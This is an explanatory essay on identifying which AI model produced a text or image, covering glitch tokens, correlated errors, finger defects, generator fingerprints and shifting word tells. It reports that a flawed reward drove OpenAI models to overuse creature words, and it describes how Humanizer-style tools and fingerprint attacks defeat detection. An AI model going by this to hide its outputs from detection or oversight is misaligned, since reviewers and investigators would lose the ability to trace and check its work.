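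The family may also belong to a different company from the one selling the model. A company that builds on another lab's open model normally keeps that model's tokenizer, even if further training changes the style. For example, if Nvidia's Llama-based Nemotron kept Llama's tokenizer, its token counts would point to Llama, although its one-word answers were closer to Qwen's. The two kinds of evidence can disagree and both be right because they reflect different stages of a model's development.

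Some tokens allow a different test. Labs create a tokenizer separately from training the model, so the tokenizer's vocabulary can include strings that the model almost never sees in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that these "glitch tokens" can cause unwanted behaviour. The simplest way to find them is to ask the model to repeat a token exactly. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* catalogues results from an automatic test of DeepSeek's entire 128,000-token vocabulary. Willison reports, in a post with the same title, that the model mistook one token, "Nameeee" with a space before it, sometimes for emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression.

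A model with another tokenizer would probably split "Nameeee" into more familiar pieces and repeat it correctly. If an anonymous model mishandled several of DeepSeek's glitch tokens, that would be good evidence that it used DeepSeek's vocabulary. Handling them correctly would be weaker evidence against DeepSeek, since a newer DeepSeek model might have had more examples of them in its training data.

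Both tests require access to the model. A finished essay contains no record of where one token ended and the next began, so a teacher could not count the tokens its source model used.

### Deleting and planting slips

A single "oaicite" is stronger evidence than a page of spaced dashes, because human writers and other companies' models also use spaced dashes. But most AI outputs contain no leftover markup, so its absence proves very little. Style is useful for these outputs because it is present in every sentence.

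Slips are also much easier to remove than the style of a whole report, since deleting a marker takes only a few keystrokes. On the day of the Post's story, updates to the MAHA report on the White House website removed one "oaicite" marker by mid-afternoon and a second that evening. Weber and Gilbert could still describe the markers because they had the original version. Wikipedia's guide advises editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem, because removing them can make AI text harder to detect while leaving its errors in place.

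Planting a marker is equally easy. Someone who wanted to discredit an honest report could add "oaicite" to one of its links, and a student who had used Claude could add ChatGPT's tag to mislead a teacher. So investigators should find out where a file came from and who could have edited it. An outsider is unlikely to have tampered with the MAHA report, because the markers were in the version on the White House website. The same list of references also included nonexistent studies, which makes it more likely that the markers came from real use of a chatbot.

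## Mistakes as tells: wrong answers and malformed hands

Hardly any other model makes the mistake of putting a stray 极 in a file path. Most mistakes are less distinctive. Several models may give the same wrong date, and many image generators have drawn hands with six fingers. Such errors can still help identify a model, but how much they help depends on how many other models make them, which changes as models improve.

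### Why a shared wrong answer is informative

If two students sitting side by side both write that the Battle of Hastings was in 1076, their teacher may well suspect copying. The correct date, 1066, would be no evidence of copying, because a question usually has one right answer, which any competent student can reach alone, and many wrong ones.

The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. They may be copies of one model that always give the same answer, or unrelated. For simplicity, assume that unrelated models err independently and choose each of the three wrong options equally often.

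| Result on one question | Probability if copies | Probability if unrelated | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 1.1 |
| Same wrong answer | 10% | 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.33% | 30 |
| Different answers | 0% | 18.67% | 0 |

It takes about 32 shared right answers to provide as much evidence of copying as one shared wrong answer.

A ratio of 30 is probably much too high for real models, because they choose some wrong options more often than others and some questions are hard for all models. If unrelated models that both err choose the same option 60% of the time, the ratio falls to about 17. If they also tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 6% of questions instead of 1%, it falls to about 2.8.

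### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. It compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. On the leaderboard run by the model-hosting site Hugging Face, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

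Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much kinship and ability contribute. Their results predict these rates of agreement when both models are wrong:

| Pair of models | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 62% | 46% |
| Average accuracy, same company and architecture | No data | 54% |
| High accuracy (one standard deviation above average), different companies | 74% | 45% |

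The Hugging Face column leaves aside other factors, such as similarity in size.

On HELM, two accurate models from rival companies should share more wrong answers than two average models from the same company. An investigator who treated many shared errors as proof of copying could therefore wrongly accuse a lab that had simply built an accurate model. Whether two models are related matters more on Hugging Face, which records each model's architecture.

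In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. The more accurate models again tended to err in the same direction. Whether models came from the same company made no clear difference.

Extreme agreement can still reveal a relationship between two particular models. A Llama model that can process images and an earlier text-only Llama gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, presumably because Meta built one on the other. For Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, so their wrong answers differed on only about four. Similar ability can't plausibly explain this much agreement. The two names may have referred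 to nearly the same model, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers twice, but we can't tell which from the errors.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) used correlated errors to arrange 37 models in a family tree. All 37 failed on 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On those questions, the share of models that gave the most popular wrong answer ranged fairly evenly from 23%, about what chance would produce, to 100%. A question that draws the same wrong answer from every model is useless for telling them apart, much like asking models to name a tree when they nearly always say "oak".

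### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Accurate models agree often simply because they are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate agree on at least 81% of questions, while two that are 50% accurate may agree on as few as 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure of similarity, CAPA, that allows for this:

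similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would. A higher score means that they agree more often than that. When every question has the same number of options, the expected agreement is:

expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (number of options − 1)

Here a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. The first part covers cases where both are right, and the rest covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option.

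Suppose two models, each 90% accurate, answer 100 questions with ten options each. Their expected agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/9, or about 0.811. Both are right on 86 questions, only one is right on eight, and both are wrong on six. If they choose the same wrong option on four of those six, they agree on 90 questions, and their similarity is (0.90 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or 0.47. If they never choose the same wrong option, their similarity is 0.26. An older measure, error consistency, would give both cases the same score because it depends only on whether each answer is right.

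CAPA also uses the probability a model gives to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ, but their probabilities are almost identical. Goel and colleagues calculate the observed agreement on a question by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products.

They applied the measure to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, using two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, both overall and within individual subjects. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Excluding pairs from the same developer removes the most obvious effect of shared origins, but a lab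 can also train its model on a competitor's outputs.

The trend probably arises because strong models can reject the absurd options, so when they err, they choose the same wrong answer, the most plausible one. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one. Some shared "errors" may also be correct answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong.

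*ADAGE* (2026), which gave 14 models analogy questions in several languages, supports this explanation. When several models failed on a question, they tended to choose the same wrong option. When the stronger models erred, they also chose near misses more often than random options, by 16.2 percentage points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, their errors spread almost evenly over the three types of wrong option. The smallest Gemma, with 270 million parameters, chose option D 89.6% of the time. This habit is far more distinctive than choosing a plausible wrong answer, but the model was too weak to follow the test's format.

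Agreement was even higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models. Those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When two models both fail such a question, their answers are therefore at most about 1.15 times as likely to match if they are copies as if they are not (1 / 0.87), so shared mistakes about Colombian law are very weak evidence that two models are related.

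Better models also make fewer mistakes to compare. In 1,000 questions, a model with 90% accuracy makes 100 errors and one with 99% accuracy makes ten. Harder questions can produce more errors, but the tester has to keep finding harder questions as models improve. As with one-word answers, the tester also needs access to the models.

### Hands in generated pictures

Morelli compared hands because he thought each painter drew them in a habitual way. Hands in AI pictures became notorious because generators drew them wrongly. *Prompt-Propose-Verify* (2023) reports a test in which researchers generated 100 pictures of hands with Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open generator that year. The fingers were distinct in 97 of the pictures, and the most common count was six.

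*How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide for the public, lists missing, extra and merged fingers, absent fingernails and unlikely proportions as signs of AI generation, but warns that they don't prove it, since real bodies vary. An extra finger is better evidence than a missing one, which may be folded or hidden. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025), which tested Stable Diffusion 3.5, counted a hand as faulty only if it had at least six fingers.

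Viewers don't always notice bad anatomy. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), more than 50,000 people tried to tell photographs from 450 AI pictures. Pictures with anatomical faults were easier to recognise as AI-generated than pictures with functional faults, such as objects that could not work. But for 21.4% of the pictures with anatomical faults, 40 to 60% of answers were correct, which is close to guessing.

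People have become worse at recognising AI pictures as the generators have improved. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults recognised about 71% of pictures from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, reports that 62% of about 287,000 judgements were correct in a Microsoft quiz that mixed real and AI pictures. These figures reflect every kind of clue, not just hands, but an expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* in July 2026 named distorted fingers among the signs that have largely disappeared.

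Some other research from 2026 seems to contradict the expert. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (2026), 23 people inspected 600 pictures from the generators Imagen, Midjourney and FLUX. The pictures they found free of defects included 18 of people or hands and 136 of objects or scenes. *ArtifactLens* (2026) examined five collections of faulty AI pictures, and the most common label in each concerned hands, with shares from 24% to 63%. Hands and limbs were also the most common location of faults in the pictures collected for *SalArt-VQA* (2026).

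Much of the disagreement comes from researchers counting different things. The 23 participants were looking for any defect, including a picture that looked artificial overall. Collections of faulty pictures show where faults occur, but not how often a generator makes them. Hands therefore still seem to be the most likely place for a mistake, even though obvious mistakes there are much rarer than in 2023. No single series of tests has measured the decline, so its size is uncertain.

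A sixth finger was useful for telling AI pictures from photographs, but it was never good evidence of which generator made a picture, because many generators drew extra fingers. Now that the leading generators seldom do, a sixth finger also suggests an older or weaker model. It doesn't show when the picture was made, because anyone can still run Stable Diffusion XL. A well-formed hand is hardly evidence of a picture's source, since both photographs and good generators' pictures have them.

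The type of defect may reveal more about the source. Participants in *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* found fault with the overall appearance of half of Imagen's pictures, which often looked unrealistic or like computer graphics. Midjourney's looked more realistic, but 72 of them had faults in the details. These tendencies could support only a weak guess about which model made a single picture.

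### The yellow cast of GPT-4o's pictures

Colour was a better clue to which company's model had made a picture. After OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, many of the pictures had a yellowish tint. To find out whether users' prompts were responsible, Freepik, a company that offers stock pictures and AI image tools, gave the model high-quality pictures and asked for exact copies. According to Freepik's *Fixing OpenAI’s color bias with simple RGB scaling*, every copy was warmer than its original. This was a good test because the copies should have had the same colours as the originals.

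The cause of ChatGPT's yellow tint is uncertain. TechRadar's *Tired of that yellow tint in ChatGPT images?* mentions theories that the model was imitating old paintings or had learned from many warm-toned pictures. It also reports the tint, to varying degrees, in pictures as different as a birthday invitation and a cat dressed as a gladiator. A tint that appears across unrelated subjects is useful for attribution, but users can easily remove it by asking for a neutral white balance or correcting the colours afterwards. Even when nobody has removed it, the tint is only moderate evidence, because sunsets and old photographs are yellowish too.

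The cast seems to have faded in later models, but the evidence is thin. In an April forum post, *I showed my son the GPT Image 2 leaks*, Azael123 (2026) asked whether the yellow filter was "finally gone", which suggests that at least one user had still been seeing it in earlier models. In September, OpenAI promised "more natural lighting" in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), which could include more neutral colours but is not a measurement of them. Repeating Freepik's copying test on the new model would give a clearer answer. If the cast has gone, it now points to OpenAI's older generators rather than to all of them.

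### Traces too faint to see

Image generators also leave patterns that viewers cannot see. Forensic scientists use similar patterns to identify digital cameras. Small manufacturing differences make the pixels of each sensor respond slightly unevenly, which leaves the same faint pattern on every photograph the camera takes.

Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for such patterns in pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one producing pictures and the other trying to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers filtered the fine noise out of each picture and subtracted the result from the original. They assumed that what was left, the residual, had two parts:

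residual = the generator's pattern + a random remainder

Every picture from a generator has the same pattern in its residual, while the rest of the residual varies. Averaging many residuals therefore keeps the pattern and largely cancels the rest. With 512 pictures, the varying part shrinks to about 1/23 of its usual size, because averaging divides it by the square root of the number of pictures.

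To attribute a new picture, Marra and colleagues compared its residual with the patterns of 20 GANs and two Nikon cameras and chose the closest. They were right 90.3% of the time, while random guessing would be right 4.5% of the time. GANs with the same architecture had slightly similar patterns, and the researchers most often confused two sources that used the same generator with different settings.

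Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a classifier to find the traces instead. It identified which of four GANs had made an image, or that the image was a real photograph, with 99.4% accuracy for faces and 98.6% for bedrooms. On the same pictures, Marra's method scored 86.6% and 67.8%.

Yu and colleagues then trained one type of GAN ten times on the same data, changing only the random numbers used to start the training. Given a face, their classifier identified which of the ten GANs had made it, or that it was a real photograph, 99.1% of the time. As a check, they trained two GANs from the same random start, and the classifier could not tell them apart. Classifiers are far less precise with a single text, where even two sizes of Llama are hard to separate.

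Visible faults did not explain the result. When Yu and colleagues kept only the 10% of pictures that most resembled real photographs, attribution accuracy for faces was 99.9%. With only a 24-by-24-pixel patch of a 128-by-128-pixel face, accuracy was 99.2%.

The classifier had 100,000 training pictures from each source and a closed list of candidates. Image generators have also changed since 2018. Klier and Baier (2026) found that the noise in AI pictures is not mainly additive, so Marra's simple sum describes it poorly. Researchers have still found usable traces. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) uses the lowest bits of the pixel values, which barely affect how a picture looks, and searches a database for examples with similar traces. A new generator can be added to the database with a few example pictures and without full retraining, which makes it easier to keep the list of candidates current.

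Ordinary handling can damage the traces. Light compression lowered the accuracy of Marra's method only from 90.3% to 90.1%. Heavier compression reduced the accuracy of Yu's classifier on faces to 8.8%, no better than guessing, though further training on compressed pictures restored it to 88.0%. But an investigator may not know how a picture has been altered, and therefore which training the classifier needs.

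In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested 14 attribution methods on 12 recent image generators against deliberate attempts to defeat them. Attackers with full knowledge of the system often removed the generator's trace in more than 80% of attempts, and those without it succeeded in more than 50%. The University of Edinburgh's *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack, study finds* adds that simple everyday edits were sometimes enough and that none of the attacks left visible signs. A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a particular generator did not make a picture found online.

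Forging another generator's trace was harder than removing one. Success varied greatly between generators, but half were vulnerable. A forger could blame a company for a harmful picture that its model never produced. Some methods withstood particular attacks, but Yao and Juarez found none that was both accurate and robust in every situation they tested.

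## GPT's goblins and how tells change between versions

In November 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its answers and asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to its cause.

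A rise of 175% makes a word 2.75 times as common, so a single use of "goblin" was only weak evidence that an answer came from GPT-5.1 rather than its predecessor. OpenAI didn't find the increase alarming. Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and the company looked into which users were getting them.

### A reward for playful answers

ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", came with hidden instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly if the models had simply picked up an internet fashion.

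The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the Nerdy personality through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. The score meant to encourage this personality unintentionally favored creature words. When the investigators compared answers to the same task, those with "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

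OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned in one setting can appear in another.

Reused training data can then strengthen the habit. Labs use some of a model's answers as examples for later training. If a few of those contain goblins, the next round of training makes goblins more likely, and the next batch of examples may contain more. This resembles distillation with a model as its own teacher. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

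OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's answers dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added a hidden instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures. Its post includes a command for running Codex without that instruction.

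An out-of-place goblin is therefore a reason to suspect an OpenAI model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. The strength of this evidence is hard to calculate because OpenAI published percentage changes but no rate per million words, and no figures for other labs' models. How often goblins appeared also depended on the product and its settings, so someone who learned the tell from Nerdy conversations would not have found it in most of GPT-5.4's other answers.

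### Graphite's 90,000 articles

In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) measured how thousands of such habits differ between models. Graphite, the marketing company behind the study, collected 10,000 articles written by humans before ChatGPT's release, then had nine GPT, Claude and Gemini models write 90,000 articles on the same topics. A word, short phrase or sentence pattern counted as a tell if it was common enough to measure and a model used it at least twice as often as the human writers did. Claude Opus 5, for example, used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers did.

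The study found nearly 13,000 tells, and 65% of them were unique to one model family. GPT-6 Astra favoured corrections such as "rather than", Claude Opus 5 favoured "single most", and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured "furthermore". That share probably overstates how distinctive the families are, because a phrase that Claude uses 2.1 times as often as people and GPT uses 1.9 times as often would count as unique to Claude. The study also compared only three families, so a "unique" tell may be common in a model that Graphite did not test, such as Kimi K3.

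Dellinger (2026), in *'This Matters'*, advises treating the results with caution because they come from a marketing company. Graphite has published its articles and lists of tells, however, so other researchers can check the counts. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that every model received one fixed prompt, with no instruction to avoid known tells or write like a person. This is a more important limitation, because the results describe articles written by default, and a student's essay prompt may produce different habits.

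Tells changed considerably between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra had about 3,700 tells and Sol had slightly fewer. Of all the tells found in at least one of the two models, only 45% appeared in both, which works out to roughly 2,300 shared tells. Astra therefore kept about 62% of Sol's tells and dropped the rest.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 six days after the study appeared, and Graphite's *AI Tells: Opus 5.5 Update* (2026) added it to the comparison. The number of tells barely changed, from 2,666 in Opus 5 to 2,548, but the use of particular phrases changed a lot:

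| Phrase | Model that used it more | Model that used it less | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is genuinely" | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 |
| "is especially helpful" | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | 12 |
| "can help you" | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | 8 |
| "in addition" | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 14 |
| "need not" | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 |
| "the most powerful" | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | 24 |
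| "not necessarily" | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 |

When a phrase is rare, the ratio of its rates in two models' writing is close to the likelihood ratio from finding it once. One "is genuinely" in an article therefore favours Opus 5 over Opus 5.5 by about 26 to 1. Changes between versions make lists of tells go out of date, but they also help identify the exact model, which is the hardest part of attribution, because a habit that never changed could identify only the family. Most articles contain few of these phrases, however. Graphite's public comparison includes terms that appear in as few as 250 of about 10,000 articles. The ratios may also shrink in a new sample, because Graphite picked striking examples from thousands of phrases.

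### The em dash

The em dash is the best-known tell. An independent researcher cited by McGill University found that GPT-4.1 used it 3.28 times as often as people do in essays. In Graphite's articles, GPT-5 still used it well above the human rate. Druck then found that GPT-6 Astra used it 88% less often than the human writers. Astra's rate is also 95% lower than GPT-5's, which means GPT-5 used about 2.4 times as many em dashes as the human writers.

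The change in Claude was more sudden. Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, which is close to the human rate, and Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or about one in 67,000 words. InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026) mentions a separate estimate by Arena.ai of a 95% drop. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 changed in the same way. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味”* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis asked it 900 questions in English and found about one em dash per 20 answers, compared with an average of 6.4 per answer for the previous version. The new answers were 43% shorter, but that accounts for little of the difference.

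An em dash is now evidence against these models. In a short, unedited passage, a single em dash favours a human writer over Opus 5.5 by more than 100 to 1. It may still point to an older Claude, so anyone using this tell has to know which models were available when the text was written.

The spacing around em dashes used to be another clue. *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from* describes a small test, which its author, Keleher, calls superficial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 62 spaced em dashes and no unspaced ones, while GPT-4.1 produced six spaced and 52 unspaced. A model that hardly uses em dashes leaves almost no spacing to check.

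### Why other tells replace the famous ones

Druck tracked 11 well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", and found that their average strength had fallen by 21 to 50% across the three families. Thousands of less familiar tells remained. The most extreme in Opus 5.5 was "this matters", which was 116 times as common as in the human articles. "Looking ahead the" was 40 times as common, and "dependable" was 23 times as common.

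Druck told Franzen that the labs probably test for certain well-known habits and try to remove them. This is a guess, but it would explain the pattern. Each new model learns from different examples and rewards, which make thousands of habits more or less common. A lab that checks for em dashes and "delve" can train them away before release, but it is unlikely to check for "looking ahead the", so that phrase stays until readers notice it.

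Suppressing one habit may also produce another. A model that no longer uses em dashes has to join or separate its clauses another way. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing associates the newest models with shorter sentences and many more full stops and commas. It also describes "Y rather than X" as particularly common in recent output, alongside the older "not just X, but Y". Both express the same contrast, so training against the older form might encourage the newer one. None of these sources reports an experiment that tests this.

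Some of the fading would happen even if no lab tried to remove the tells. People chose the famous tells because those habits were extreme in earlier models. If habits drift up and down at random between versions, the most extreme ones will usually become less extreme, and a search of the new model will find others that have just become more common. Random drift could account for part of a 21% decline, but it is a poor explanation for a 99% fall in em dashes between two consecutive versions of Claude.

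### Larger models, newer models and rival models

People sometimes expect AI writing to become less recognisable as models "scale". That could mean that larger models have weaker tells, that newer models do, or that rival labs' models are becoming more alike, and the evidence differs for each claim.

On size, Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared 13 models using 24 features of style, such as headings, semicolons and "in conclusion". Each model wrote 1,000 texts. For every feature, Mahapatra calculated:

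amplification = frequency in the model's texts / frequency in a large collection of human writing

A value of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as people do. The rank correlation between a model's size and its average amplification was 0.21, with a p-value of 0.49. If size made no difference, a correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about half the time.

With only 13 models, the test could have missed a substantial effect. A correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and the result is compatible with true correlations from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. Ten of the models had between 410 million and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The other three were commercial models whose makers have not disclosed their sizes. All the texts were explanatory English prose, written in response to 15 requests.

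The average also depends heavily on formatting. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model used headings about 2,100 times as often as the human writers, and three formatting features explained 98.4% of the variation in the overall scores. Mahapatra's result therefore mostly reflects headings and lists, and it measures distance from human writing, not how easily one model can be told from another. It is not good evidence that size alone removes tells, but it doesn't rule that out.

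Newer releases don't all move in the same direction either. Franzen reports 3,746 tells for Claude Opus 4 and 3,059 for Opus 4.6, so Claude's total has fallen with each version tested. GPT's rose slightly from Sol to Astra. Graphite also measured how much each model's distribution of words differs from that of the human writers, with lower scores for closer matches. Claude's score fell from 0.064 for Opus 5 to 0.052 for Opus 5.5, while GPT's rose from 0.101 for Sol to 0.109 for Astra. Other kinds of tell have weakened more consistently, since newer models make fewer mistakes and, in four of six lineages, give more conventional one-word answers.

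The best evidence of convergence between labs concerns how dense their models' prose has become. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied nine recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Zhipu and Moonshot in conversations, coding sessions and essays. They counted features that psychologists associate with difficult reading:

| Feature | Example |
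|---|---|
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| A noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| A lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "the conversation is eating its own tail" |
| A relative clause without "that" | "a name he'd never hear" |

They also counted rare word combinations and measured the distance between grammatically linked words. All nine models used rare combinations and inanimate subjects of this kind more often than human writers did. In conversation, most of the models also stacked more nouns, dropped "that" more often and put linked words further apart.

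To check that the subject matter wasn't causing the features, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Most of the features became rarer, so the models had been choosing dense wording when plainer wording was available. The drop was smaller in essays than in conversations and coding sessions.

Clark and colleagues suspect that labs cause this by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming while limiting length, because a dense answer can then score as well as a clear one. They tested this by training a small Qwen model to turn lists of facts into sentences, with a penalty for length. The training shifted the model toward shorter forms, such as "sure she left" instead of "sure that she left", even in some expressions that were not in its training. The shift carried over to only one of four unrelated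 constructions, and only when nothing held the model close to its original style. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make prose denser, but not that this happened in the leading models.

A shared dense style helps readers recognise recent AI writing but is much less useful for identifying the lab behind it. The style may explain part of Kimi K3's resemblance to Claude. But Clark and colleagues also found large differences between model families. Together with Graphite's thousands of family-specific phrases, these differences suggest that models from different labs can share some traits and still be easy to tell apart by others. The shared style also may not last. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, although the difference was clear in only eight.

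### How publicity removes a tell

Once a tell is well known, developers have a reason to remove it and users have a reason to hide it. OpenAI changed its training to remove goblins and added an instruction to Codex to hide them. Users at first had trouble getting rid of em dashes, even when they asked. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive announced that ChatGPT now followed a standing instruction to avoid them, as TBPN Digest (2025) reports.

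People also use Wikipedia's guide to remove signs of AI from their writing. In August 2025, *How to disguise your AI writing* (Smith, 2025) recommended it for this purpose. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen turned it into a free tool called Humanizer, which gives Anthropic's Claude Code 24 patterns from the guide to avoid. Chen said that with such a list, "you can just tell your LLM to… not do that", as quoted in beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*.

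More than 1,600 people bookmarked Humanizer on the code-sharing site GitHub within about two days. According to Agentpedia, the number had reached about 16,800 by March, and the tool's list had grown to 29 patterns. The documentation for Chen's *Humanizer* shows that Nous Research, which makes the AI agent Hermes, now includes the tool by default. Another tool, *de llm*, combines Wikipedia's guide with a list of overused words from research on medical abstracts.

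These tools target tells that somebody has written down. Humanizer's 29 patterns are broad, but Graphite found more than 2,500 tells in Opus 5.5 alone, and a model following the tool's rules may keep most of them. Statistical methods are also harder to evade. Epoch AI had models imitate the style of 99 human authors, and two commercial detectors missed only 10.1% and 10.8% of the passages. The detectors only had to recognize AI text, not identify which model wrote it, but the accuracy of the eight-model classifier described earlier also stayed well above chance after paraphrasing.

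The most durable tells are likely to be the ones that a person reading a single text cannot see, because developers and users miss inconspicuous habits, as copyists missed earlobes. Readers can easily notice and report a goblin in an answer about tax, but few would complain about how often a model uses "need not".

Human writers are changing their habits as well. TBPN Digest mentions a beauty influencer who told followers to remove em dashes to avoid being accused of using AI. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) describes how, in May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI because of an em dash in a post about a tennis player. Drucker has heard of similar caution among writers but has not measured it. If many people give up the em dash, the human rate that Graphite took from articles written before ChatGPT will be too high for new texts, and any likelihood ratio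 based on it will be inaccurate.

### How long a list of tells lasts

"Delve" has the longest record. *de llm* cites an analysis of 15.1 million medical abstracts in which "delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as earlier trends predicted. Wikipedia's guide reports that ChatGPT overused "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, used it less later that year, and largely stopped in 2025. The word was thus a good sign of ChatGPT for less than two years. The guide now divides overused words into four periods:

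| Period | OpenAI model of the time | Words listed | Of these, also on the previous list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | GPT-4 | 19, including "delve" and "tapestry" | |
| Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-4o | 12, including "fostering" and "vibrant" | 7 |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | GPT-5 | 4, including "enhance" and "showcasing" | 4 |
| From mid-2026 | GPT-6 | 13, including "dependable" and "quietly" | None |

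According to the guide, these periods have no sharp boundaries. Its editors compiled the lists from their own observations and published studies, so a word's absence from a later list doesn't prove that models stopped using it. The labels can also mislead. The guide lists "dependable", "steady" and "matters" under GPT-6, but Graphite found all three, or phrases containing them, among the tells of Claude Opus 5.5.

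A general list for recognising AI writing therefore seems to need replacing about once a year, while a list meant to identify particular models needs an update with every release. OpenAI went from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with at least GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 in between, or a new version every two or three months. If each version dropped 38% of the previous one's tells, as Astra did, less than a quarter of a list would still apply after three releases. This estimate is rough because it assumes that one measured change is typical and that old habits are as likely to disappear as new ones.

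Trained classifiers seem to lose accuracy more slowly than lists of phrases, because they combine many small habits, some of which persist between versions. Ko and colleagues' system made far more errors on texts from newer model versions, but it still identified the right model family for most of them.

Old lists of tells are still useful for examining old texts, such as checking an essay from early 2024 for "delve", regardless of how often current models use the word. A tell that newer models have dropped can also suggest when a text was written, much as the pigment lead-tin yellow helped date the painting *Young Woman Seated at the Virginals*. This inference is weaker for AI text because people still use old open models.
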